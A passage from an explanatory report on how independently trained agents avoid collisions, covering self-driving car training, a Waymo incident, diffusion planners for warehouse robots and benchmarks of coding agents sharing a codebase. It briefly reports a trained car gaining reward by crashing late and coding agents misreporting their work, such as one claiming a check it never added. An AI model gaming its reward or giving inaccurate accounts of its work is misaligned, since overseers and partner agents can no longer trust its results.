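| Ignore | The cars drive on | Avoidance, if there is a penalty | Roads blocked by crashed cars |
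| Remove | The cars disappear | A crash means losing the goal | Roads blocked by crashed cars, and what the removed cars would have done next |
| Stop | The cars stay where they are | Avoidance, and driving around stopped cars | Which later failures began with one crash |

With "ignore", cars need a collision penalty to learn to avoid each other. Early in training, they drive almost at random and crash far more often than they arrive, so nearly all their feedback is negative. They may then stop moving to avoid the penalties. The researchers prevented this by rewarding varied actions.

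The size of the penalty also matters. If a car can reach its goal only by driving through another car, and is penalized once for the contact, it ends with $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$ points, whereas waiting until time runs out earns none. Such a car can therefore gain by crashing near the end of its nine seconds.

With "remove", training needs no crash penalty, so a car that crashes early gets zero reward and cars are less likely to freeze. But most cars crash within ten steps at first, so they get little practice with the later parts of a trip. A policy trained this way may also behave oddly in a simulator or on a road where crashed cars stay in place.

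"Stop" is closest to a real crash, but it makes learning harder because the other cars must find a way around. It also changes what the scores mean, because if two cars crash in a narrow street and block a third, one mistake prevents three cars from arriving. With "ignore", all three could still arrive, and with "remove", the third could get through.

### Two Waymo cars on a dead-end street

Two driverless Waymo cars apparently hit each other in San Francisco on 6 December 2025. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* describes a video of them standing in the middle of a street, blocking a third Waymo that was coming downhill. Waymo said that the two cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street. The cars had no passengers, and the company said it was looking into the incident.

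The incident shows only that cars from one fleet meet in tight places, and that a contact too slight to injure anyone can still block a street. It gives no evidence about how Waymo trains its cars, including whether each car trains alone.

Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies autonomous vehicles, told KTVU that the fleet's cars are much safer overall than human drivers. He also pointed out that engineers can send a software fix to every car at once. This is possible because the cars run copies of the same software, so they may also all share a fault until the fix arrives.

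A fleet's overall crash record can be good and still show little about contacts between its own cars. The record depends on which crashes are counted. For human drivers, Cornelisse and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States, but one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. A record limited to police reports could easily leave out a low-speed contact between two empty cars.

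To measure how well its cars avoid each other, an operator would have to divide the number of contacts between them by the number of times they met. The total number of contacts would not be enough, because it depends on the size of the fleet. If a fleet doubles on the same streets and its cars spread out as before, each car meets twice as many others from the fleet, so the total number of such meetings roughly quadruples, while meetings with human drivers only double.

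## Warehouse planners that learn from one robot and check for conflicts

A warehouse operator controls every robot, so the robots do not have to avoid each other on their own. A central program can plan all the paths, compare them and fix any that would collide before the robots move. The model that generates the paths can therefore learn from one robot alone, and every robot can use a copy of it.

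Copies of a single-robot planner need their paths checked against each other for conflicts. In *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation*, Luan, Goh and colleagues (2025) used path models trained on single robots to generate paths for four robots without coordinating them. On an empty map, 62% of the sets of four paths were free of contact between robots. On a map where every robot circles a central obstacle in the same direction, only 21% were. If the six pairs collided independently, each pair would have about an 8% chance of colliding on the empty map and a 23% chance on the other.

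### How a diffusion model generates one path

The models came from Multi-robot Multi-model planning Diffusion (MMD), a system that Shaoul, Mishani and colleagues (2024) describe in *Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into something that resembles its training examples. In MMD, each example is the path of one simulated robot, stored as 64 positions and velocities.

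On the Highways map, the example paths run counterclockwise around the central obstacle. On the Conveyor map, they pass through one of two narrow corridors, each with its own direction of travel. On the Drop-Region map, they include a pause beside a package chute. On the Empty map, they are straight lines.

During training, the program adds noise to the examples and the network learns to remove it. The program then generates a new path as follows:

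1. It starts with 64 random points.
2. The network estimates a slightly less noisy version of the whole path.
3. The program moves this estimate away from obstacles and towards smoother motion, then adds a little fresh noise.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has done them 25 times.

If $\tau_k$ is the path with $k$ steps left and $\mu_\theta$ is the network's estimate, each round computes

$$\tau_{k-1} = \mu_\theta(\tau_k) - \eta_k \nabla J\big(\mu_\theta(\tau_k)\big) + \text{noise}$$

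The cost $J$ is high for paths that hit obstacles or turn sharply, and $\eta_k$ sets how far the program moves the path to reduce $J$. Researchers call this correction guidance. The network itself receives no information about other robots.

### A crossing worked by hand

MMD coordinates the paths with conflict-based search, which Guni Sharon and colleagues published in 2015. The search is easiest to follow on a grid where a robot can move one cell or wait at each step. Suppose robot A has to travel east from cell (0,2) to (4,2), and robot B north from (2,0) to (2,4). Each robot plans its shortest path as if the other were not there.

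| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, planning alone | (0,2) | (1,2) | (2,2) | (3,2) | (4,2) | (4,2) |
| B, planning alone | (2,0) | (2,1) | (2,2) | (2,3) | (2,4) | (2,4) |
| A, after replanning | (0,2) | (1,2) | (1,2) | (2,2) | (3,2) | (4,2) |

Both robots are in cell (2,2) at step 2. The search creates two alternatives, one in which A can't be in that cell at that step and one in which B can't. In the first, the program replans A's path and leaves B's unchanged. A waits for one step and enters (2,2) at step 3, when B has moved on to (2,3). The paths no longer conflict, so the search stops, and A arrives one step late.

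Restricting B would have worked equally well here. The search keeps both alternatives because in other cases one robot may have nowhere to wait. The robots can run identical planners because the constraint determines which goes first, as the radio address does for two aircraft.

If the new path runs into a third robot, the search splits again and keeps the earlier constraints. Ten conflicts in a row could produce up to $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, combinations of constraints. The two hospital robots could cause that many conflicts by themselves, because each constraint forbids only one cell at one step. A robot that waits one step soon meets the other again elsewhere in the corridor.

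### From grid cells to generated paths

MMD keeps this search but generates the paths with the diffusion model. When two robots collide at point $p$, it picks one of them and adds a penalty to the cost $J$ that guides that robot's path:

$$J_c = \sum_h \max\big(\epsilon r - d_h,\ 0\big)$$

Here $d_h$ is the robot's distance from $p$ at time step $h$, $r$ is the radius of the forbidden circle and $\epsilon \ge 1$ adds a margin. The sum covers the moment of the collision and two time steps on either side. On maps two units wide, with robots 0.1 units across, Shaoul and colleagues set $r$ to 0.12.

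The penalty pushes the path away from the circle, but the path can still enter it. MMD therefore checks the new path and adds more constraints if it still collides. It returns a plan only if it finds no conflict, and otherwise continues until it runs out of time.

Several additions make the search faster. MMD generates a batch of candidate paths for each robot and uses the one with the fewest collisions. It always continues from the alternative with the fewest remaining conflicts. A penalty a tenth as strong also steers each path away from the other robots' current paths. When MMD replans, it adds a little noise to the old path and removes that noise in three steps, which is much quicker than starting over from random points.

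### How many robots MMD can handle

Shaoul and colleagues compared MMD with a single diffusion model that generates all the robots' paths together. They trained a separate joint model for each group size and ran 50 problems per size on each map.

| Robots | MMD, Empty | Joint model, Empty | MMD, Highways | Joint model, Highways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 62% | 98% | 0% |
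| 9 | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |

The paper's text says MMD solved all 300 problems, but these percentages imply three failures. The joint model in the comparison also had poor training data. Its examples combined single-robot paths that happened not to collide, so they did not show robots making way for each other.

Harder tests had a limit of 60 seconds and ten problems per group size. With plain conflict-based search, MMD solved none of the 12-robot problems on the Highways, Conveyor or Drop-Region maps. With all the additions, it solved every Highways problem with 20 robots in an average of 46 seconds, compared with under four seconds for three robots. On the Conveyor map, it solved 90% of problems with 15 robots and none with 20.

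The counterclockwise pattern on the Highways map probably helped, much as the clockwise rule helped agents that planned alone. The pattern often brings robots together, which is consistent with the many collisions between uncoordinated copies. But robots travelling in the same direction can usually resolve a conflict if one falls slightly behind.

A conventional grid planner, guided by how often the training paths used each part of the map, also solved every Conveyor problem with 20 robots, but only 11% of its paths followed the required pattern through the corridors. MMD's paths followed it 96% of the time with 15 robots. The diffusion model's main benefit was therefore to keep robots on the demonstrated routes.

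### When the single-robot model is at fault

A team plan can fail even if the search handles every conflict well, because one robot's path may run into a wall. Nudelman, Atzmon and Tirer (2026) tested this in *Spatially Conditioned Trajectory Diffusion* by replacing MMD's path generator and keeping its search. The network in their model, SCTD, takes an obstacle map as input and learns from single-robot paths on many different maps. MMD's network has no such input and relies on guidance to avoid obstacles.

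On new maps, with 64 candidate paths per problem, MMD's generator found a usable path for a lone robot 89.4% of the time, and SCTD did so 99.2% of the time. If these were the only failures, and each robot failed independently, a team of $n$ robots would succeed with probability $0.894^n$ or $0.992^n$. The table compares these predictions with the measured results for teams given 180 seconds per problem.

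| Robots | MMD, measured | MMD, predicted | SCTD, measured | SCTD, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.8% | 71% | 96.7% | 98% |
| 6 | 50.1% | 51% | 90.3% | 95% |
| 9 | 33.5% | 36% | 82.2% | 93% |
| 12 | 22.1% | 26% | 71.3% | 91% |
| 15 | 15.1% | 19% | 60.3% | 89% |

MMD's results are close to the prediction, so most of its failures on these maps probably came from obstacles and few from other robots. SCTD falls well below its prediction in large teams, where coordination becomes the main difficulty. The team problems used different maps from the single-robot test, so the comparison is approximate. The planner in *Model-Based Diffusion Optimal Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2026) also uses conflict-based search but enforces safety constraints while it generates each robot's path.

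### Shaping all the paths at once

Conflict-based search waits until the paths are complete and then repairs them. A program can also generate all the paths together and keep them apart as they take shape. Luan and colleagues did this with MMD's single-robot models, without retraining them. Their method is called Projected Coupled Diffusion (PCD). For two robots with unfinished paths $X$ and $Y$, each step updates $X$ by

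$$X \leftarrow \Pi\big(X + \delta\, s(X) - \gamma\delta\, \nabla_X c(X,Y) + \text{noise}\big)$$

and updates $Y$ in the same way. The network's correction $s(X)$ makes the path more like the training data, and $\delta$ is the step size. The cost $c$ is high when the robots come close, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. Finally, $\Pi$ replaces the path with the nearest one that obeys a speed limit. Each update therefore needs the other robots' entire unfinished paths.

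With four robots, PCD raised the share of sets of paths without contact between robots from 62% to 99.3% on the Empty map, and from 21% to 99.6% on the Highways map. All of PCD's paths obeyed the speed limit. MMD avoided every collision in the same test but often broke the limit, which it had no way to enforce.

SMD, the system in *Simultaneous Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Projected Diffusion Models* (Liang, Christopher and colleagues, 2025), requires a minimum distance between robots, whereas PCD only penalizes closeness. After each diffusion step, SMD searches for the nearest set of paths in which every pair of robots keeps that distance at all times. The paper compares SMD with MMD and a conventional grid planner on 250 problems for each type of map and group size.

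| Map | Robots | SMD | MMD | Grid planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 obstacles | 9 | 96% | 27% | 93% |
| Warehouse shelves | 9 | 93% | 45% | 100% |
| Rooms with doors | 9 | 96% | 0% | 99% |
| Narrow corridor | 2 | 100% | 0% | 71% |

In the corridor, two robots had to swap places using one slightly wider spot. Liang and colleagues say MMD failed because its guidance makes small local corrections and cannot send one robot to the wider spot first.

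However, the researchers trained SMD on multi-robot plans generated by MMD, not on single-robot data alone. SMD's success may also depend heavily on the maps. In tests by Nudelman and colleagues, it solved 33.3% of problems with three robots and none with nine.

Forcing noisy, unfinished paths to be collision-free may also pull them away from the learned patterns. Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) point this out in *DiRecT* and note that only the finished paths have to be safe. At each step, their method predicts the finished paths, finds the nearest safe version of them and shifts the noisy paths by a corresponding amount.

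In a maze with one moving ball and newly added obstacles, this gave 97% safe runs, compared with 22% when the program corrected the noisy path directly. It took about 18 seconds per path, while the unconstrained model took 0.3 seconds. Giaretta and colleagues also used a model trained on single robots to plan paths for groups of 4 to 20 robots on MMD's maps. A larger share of these paths met all the constraints than with PCD or MMD.

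### Replanning only after an alert

These methods give one program control over every path. In *Towards Information-Optimized Multi-Agent Path Finding*, by Muppasani, Dey and colleagues (2025), each robot instead plans for itself and receives information about the others only when their plans conflict. Their system, IC-MAPF, uses copies of a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a small maze, where a single agent learned among up to four obstacles that moved along fixed paths.

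Each robot sends its planned path to a central detector. If two plans conflict, the program normally picks the robot with the fewest other conflicts ahead and tries increasingly demanding repairs:

1. The robot moves to a nearby free cell, waits and then returns to its route.
2. It replans a short stretch as if the cells in conflict were walls.
3. It receives the other robots' planned moves for that stretch and plans around them.
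4. A conventional planner replans a small group of robots together.

The program simulates each repair against all the other plans before accepting it. If every repair fails, it parks the robot, usually at its start, and tries again once the other robots have plans without conflicts.

On a random 32-by-32 grid, IC-MAPF solved every problem with up to 80 robots, 85% with 100 and none with 128. With 128 robots, it solved every problem on a larger warehouse map, but only 5% and 0% on the other two maps. EPH, a learned method whose robots observe their neighbours and exchange messages throughout, solved 90% on the map where IC-MAPF solved none.

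IC-MAPF's advantage is that robots receive little information. Muppasani and colleagues count each position of another robot at one time step as one unit of information. With 128 robots in the warehouse, IC-MAPF used 139 units per problem and EPH used 1,502. In most of the comparisons, IC-MAPF reduced the information used by a factor of between 2 and 23.

This count leaves out the plans that robots send to the central detector. With 100 robots on the 32-by-32 grid, IC-MAPF used about 3,550 units. If each robot's first plan were as long as the average solution, 76 steps, the detector would receive about 7,600 positions before sending any alert. The system therefore limits what robots learn about each other, but the detector still receives their full plans.

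### A learned check before each move

A program can also check for collisions just before each move. *Collision GAT* (Debbas, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) presents CollisionGAT, a neural network that gives each robot a risk score based on the robots' current and proposed next positions and nearby obstacles. Like Predictive Action Refinement on the Singapore ships, it works with an existing controller, but it checks only one step ahead and leaves the controller to choose another move. It does not need the robots' goals or full routes.

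The researchers trained the network on steps that an exact geometric formula had labelled as safe or unsafe. For robots moving freely in a plane, about 87 in every 1,000 of its warnings were false alarms (a precision of .9127), and it missed about four in every 10,000 unsafe steps (a recall of .9996).

A false alarm can delay several robots. The controller slows a robot that receives a warning, stops it if the warning remains, and holds back other robots that could reach the stopped one in their next step. In 34 of 100 test runs, at least one robot never arrived, and 846 of 994 robots reached their goals. Real conflicts also contributed to these failures, and Debbas and colleagues do not report how many robots got stuck because of false alarms.

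A miss can cause a collision. If a fleet proposed 600 dangerous steps an hour, the network would miss one about every four hours at the measured rate. This estimate is uncertain because the test covered only 9,950 decisions and so can have included at most four misses. No robots collided in the 100 runs. A designer could reduce misses by lowering the score that triggers a warning, but this would cause more false alarms.

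On a grid, a separately trained version reached a precision of .9975 and detected every dangerous step in its test. All 995 robots arrived without colliding. The grid controller also searched for another route after a warning, so higher precision alone does not explain the better arrival rate.

The exact formula detects every collision between the simulated shapes. With 13 robots, the largest group tested, it would compare only 78 pairs of robots, plus any nearby obstacles. A learned check would be more useful where exact comparisons take too long, but the tests do not include such a case.

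### The case for keeping collisions separate

The strongest practical reason to separate path generation from collision checking is that developers can collect training data from one robot at a time and use the resulting model for groups of any size. Each realistic joint example requires solving a multi-robot planning problem, and a joint model like the one compared with MMD needs retraining for each group size.

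The finished plan is also easy to check for collisions, whatever network produced it. Checking a plan for 20 robots with 64 positions each takes 12,160 distance calculations. In the tests by Nudelman and colleagues, a robot typically moved about a fifth of its diameter between positions, so the check might miss a slight graze but not two robots passing through each other. By contrast, tests of a policy trained among its own copies give only a collision rate.

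But this check covers only the plan, and a real robot may slip or run late. Shaoul and colleagues assume that every robot follows its path exactly and that the planner knows the future movements of everything else on the floor, which is unrealistic near people. They suggest planning a short stretch, observing what happens and planning again, but have not tested this with MMD. Muppasani and colleagues ran IC-MAPF on five real robots, and the robots avoided timing errors by waiting for one another after every move.

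Computing time is also an obstacle, since a busy warehouse may not be able to wait 46 seconds for a plan. Shaoul and colleagues expect that examining several alternatives in parallel would make planning much faster. They also tested a faster method that plans the robots one at a time and penalizes collisions with those already planned. The penalties don't rule out collisions, so its plans sometimes contained them, and it solved only 30% of Conveyor problems with nine robots.

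A check can prevent collisions but still leave the robots deadlocked, as happened in the stalled runs with CollisionGAT. IC-MAPF's parking rule and joint repairs address deadlock directly. In *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination* (Gonzales, Oh and Moore, 2025), robots share several possible plans, so that if their preferred routes conflict, another combination may work. In one test, a small car failed to avoid simulated robots when it considered one route but succeeded when it considered two.

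Repairs can also make paths less like the training data. Luan and colleagues scored paths' similarity to the data from 0 to 1 on the Empty map, where paths should be straight. Without coordination, the least faithful of the four robots averaged 0.99. A penalty that acted only at close range lowered this to 0.96, but one that pushed robots apart at any distance lowered it to 0.49.

If the robots only have to reach their goals, their paths need not resemble the data, and a conventional planner may be enough. The grid planner in Liang and colleagues' tests needed no training and solved 93–100% of the problems with nine robots. Its paths were usually longer, and it assumes that robots move between grid cells at constant speed. A learned path model is more useful where robots must move smoothly or follow routes that are easier to demonstrate than to write as rules.

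## Coding agents sharing one codebase

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. Developers now run several copies of one model on the same codebase, each with its own task. Two agents collide when their edits conflict or do not work together. A warehouse program can compare all the robots' plans before any of them moves, but coding agents often work without such a planner.

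The comparison with physical contact is only partly accurate. Developers can undo an edit, and agents can send each other messages in plain English. Each agent usually works on its own copy of the code, so edits don't collide until someone merges the copies. But edits in different files can conflict without anyone noticing, while robots have to be in the same place to collide.

### Edits that merge cleanly and still fail

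Git, the standard tool for combining edits, reports a conflict when two people have changed the same lines differently. It compares only the text, so edits that merge without a conflict can still break the program.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example with a program that stores prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price after the first lookup, and changes the existing update function to clear the old copy. Another agent adds a function that changes many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each edit works alone, and the two merge without a conflict. But if someone looks up a price of 100 and a bulk update then lowers it to 80, the next lookup still returns 100 because the new function never clears the cache.

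Each agent had solved a single-agent projection, in which the other agent changes nothing. To count the resulting failures, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each edit alone and on both together. If $F_A$, $F_B$ and $F_{AB}$ are the sets of tests that fail in these three cases, the measure is

$$\Delta = |F_{AB} \setminus (F_A \cup F_B)|$$

which counts only the failures that appear when the edits are combined. The researchers' first version ran fewer tests on the separate edits than on the merged code, so it blamed the merge for faults that one edit already had.

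With the corrected measure, only 1 of 834 runs showed interference on pairs of tasks taken from real, reviewed changes to Django, a web framework. On tasks built to collide, where a scripted edit changed a function that the agent's code had to call, GPT-5.5's edits failed in 105 of 108 runs. A message describing the finished change prevented failure in 89 of the 108 runs. As with trains, the failure rate depends heavily on how often the agents' work interacts, and neither test measures how often that happens in everyday development.

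### How CooperBench pairs two agents

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested in *CooperBench* whether two agents can avoid such collisions by talking. They started from 34 real changes to 12 open-source libraries and wrote one to eleven related features to go with each. Each pair of features in the same group makes one task, so a group of six gives 15 tasks, and all the groups together give 652.

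The researchers also wrote one solution per group that implements all its features, which proves that every pair can be implemented together. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, but the reference solutions for the two features conflict in 77% of the tasks.

Each agent receives one feature and works in a separate container, where it can't see the other agent's task or code. It can send a message at any time, and the message appears in the other agent's next prompt. Each agent may take up to 100 actions.

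A program then merges the two sets of edits. If an ordinary merge doesn't produce working code, the program tries keeping both sides of each conflict, and then uses a small language model to clean up trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

Two copies of GPT-5, or two of Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that implemented both features. GPT-5 solved 315 tasks alone and 183 as a pair, and Claude solved 307 alone and 168 as a pair.

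Weak programming skills can't explain the whole gap. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could implement its own feature. Splitting the work did not make the tasks impossible, since pairs of human developers solved nine in ten under the same constraints, while the agents solved three in ten.

On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The two-agent rate implies 57% with three agents and 47% with four if each agent fails independently, or 32% and 10% if each pair of agents fails independently. The measured rates lie between these predictions.

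### Agreeing on lines but not on behaviour

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but the messages did not significantly improve success. With only an ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. After the automatic repairs, the rate was 27.9% with or without messages. The agents mostly used messages to avoid overlapping edits, many of which the merging program could have repaired.

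In one task, two agents had to extend a function in Jinja, a tool for generating web pages, that sorts items into groups. The first agent was adding an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different. The second was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages, mostly about line numbers. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both options, but it reported that the "CA"/"ca" option was on by default. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed.

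Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- **Expectation (42%):** an agent knew what its partner was doing but worked as if the partner's code would not exist.
- **Commitment (32%):** an agent did not do what it had promised, or promised something its partner could not check. One reported that it had added a check, but the merged code did not contain it.
- **Communication (26%):** the agents failed to exchange information they needed, for instance because one never answered a direct question.

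Some successful pairs coordinated without being told specifically how to divide the work. They agreed on who would do which part, reserved exact ranges of lines, or settled a disagreement by having one agent propose complete alternatives and the other choose. These exchanges were rare. Pairs that shared a plan in their first message had merge conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for other pairs, although the pairs that planned early may also have differed in other ways.

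### Agents that don't know about each other

CooperBench agents know that they have a partner. In a large company, two developers may give their agents tasks that interact without either developer knowing. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built a benchmark called ParallACT to study this case. They distinguish three kinds of task pair:

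- **Non-interacting:** one agent updates a version number and the other sets a limit on a cache. Separate edits can simply be combined, so the benchmark leaves these pairs out.
- **Complementary:** one agent writes a function that looks something up, and the other writes code that uses the result. If the function returns a list and the other code expects a dictionary, the edits merge cleanly and the program fails.
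- **Contradictory:** both agents have to change the same code in ways that an ordinary merge cannot combine. In one pair, an agent has to tighten the rules for valid variable names, while the other has to make the same function accept names with dots. A joint solution applies the new rules to each part between the dots.

The benchmark has 70 complementary and 85 contradictory pairs. The researchers checked that every pair has a joint solution, and that merging separate reference solutions to a contradictory pair does not produce one.

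The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs. Success means that the combined code passes the tests for the whole pair. Cost is the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), weighted roughly by price, relative to one agent doing both tasks.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
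| One agent after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two alternating turns each | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| At once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| At once, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| At once, free messages in a shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| At once, agreeing on changes through inboxes | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| At once, with messages and each other's task | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

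Dividing cost by success rate gives the cost per joint success. For contradictory pairs, this is 1.6 for one agent given both tasks and 2.2 for agents that take one turn each. It is about 7 for agents that work at the same time, whether they are unaware of each other or use inboxes, because the inboxes doubled the success rate but also nearly doubled the cost.

Three open-weight models, each tested with two agent programs, showed the same pattern. On average, pairs of agents working unaware of each other succeeded on 19% of contradictory tasks and 53% of complementary tasks. A single agent given both tasks succeeded on 60% and 72%.

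Agents could each complete their own task correctly and still fail as a pair. When Mediratta and colleagues let agents run the hidden tests for their own tasks, one Claude agent given both tasks solved 98% of contradictory pairs, while two agents unaware of each other solved 38%.

### Taking turns and assigning an owner

Taking turns works because the second agent starts from the first one's finished code. It uses few extra tokens, but the second agent has to wait, and the last of a hundred agents would wait for 99 others.

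Making agents wait for each other is useful only if their tasks conflict. *Claim Plane* (2026) compares agents working at the same time with agents taking turns on CooperBench tasks. On pairs of tasks labelled as conflicting, agents succeeded in 3 of 45 runs when working at the same time and in 27 of 45 when taking turns. On pairs without a conflict, they succeeded in 18 of 45 runs either way. The paper also tests a check that decides in advance whether two agents may work at the same time. One version matched the success rate of taking turns but made agents wait in 42 of the 45 runs without a conflict.

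Even agents that took turns sometimes deleted each other's work. In 23% of handovers on contradictory tasks, the second agent removed at least half the lines that the first had just added. Showing agents the history of edits raised the overall rate of such overwriting from 15% to 30%. The agents often mistook their partner's edits for a failed attempt at their own task.

Agents working at the same time usually discussed the right subject, but about a third of their messages went unread. Unlike CooperBench agents, they had to check for messages themselves, and they did so mainly at the start and end of their work. Only 21–23% of messages reached the other agent before its first edit. Some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed because they formatted the same lines differently, or because each agent left the merging to the other.

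Telling each agent its partner's task helped break this symmetry. In 85% of the conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents chose one of them to own the disputed code, and the share of runs with merge conflicts fell from 67% to 18%. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. But in 15% of conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, which loses the benefit of having two agents.

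### Newer models with a main agent in charge

Many products avoid some of these problems by giving one agent the whole job and letting it delegate parts to copies of itself, called subagents. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested this with more recent models in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* The agents had to build whole programs, and each program was scored by the share of hidden tests it passed.

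On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the average score of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. A single agent did as well or better for the same money. With Claude Opus 5.5, subagents raised the score from 90.7% to 95.5% on ten tasks from one benchmark but lowered it from 94.4% to 90.5% on ten from another.

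The gains were larger on hard tasks and shrank as single agents improved, from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. *TeamBench* (2026) similarly reports that teams help when single agents struggle and hurt performance when single agents already do well.

Having a main agent did not eliminate collisions. In one long run, subagents each wrote standard libraries for an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Two of the libraries needed access to a part of the core that no agent had provided. This missing access accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent's version passed. In another run, the main agent added an error check that rejected every program with an import line. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and missed the fault. Two of 30 long runs with subagents ended with a program that would not build, compared with none of 38 single-agent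 runs. Single agents also broke their own code with such edits, though less often and less severely.

The main agent knew the whole job and divided it, so these results do not show how well the newest models coordinate as equals. In the results above for separate agents with no one in charge, the newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and later models may do better.

### Whether the models trained for teamwork

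The studies above do not establish how companies trained these models, so calling the pairs copies of a single-agent policy is an assumption. Poor teamwork does not prove that a model trained alone. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both support subagents, so the companies may have trained their models to delegate. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Hao Zhu, one of CooperBench's lead researchers, argues that developers train models not to use language socially, but he is speaking as an outside researcher.

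Some researchers have published work on training agents for teamwork. *CoRe-Code* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a planning agent to write plans that help other agents code. The benefit of working together grew during training for all three small models tested. The CooperBench team has published a fine-tuned model called "cooperator".

Racing drones trained together learned to avoid only their training partners. Coding agents trained with copies of themselves might have the same weakness, working well with those copies but badly with another company's agent in the same codebase.
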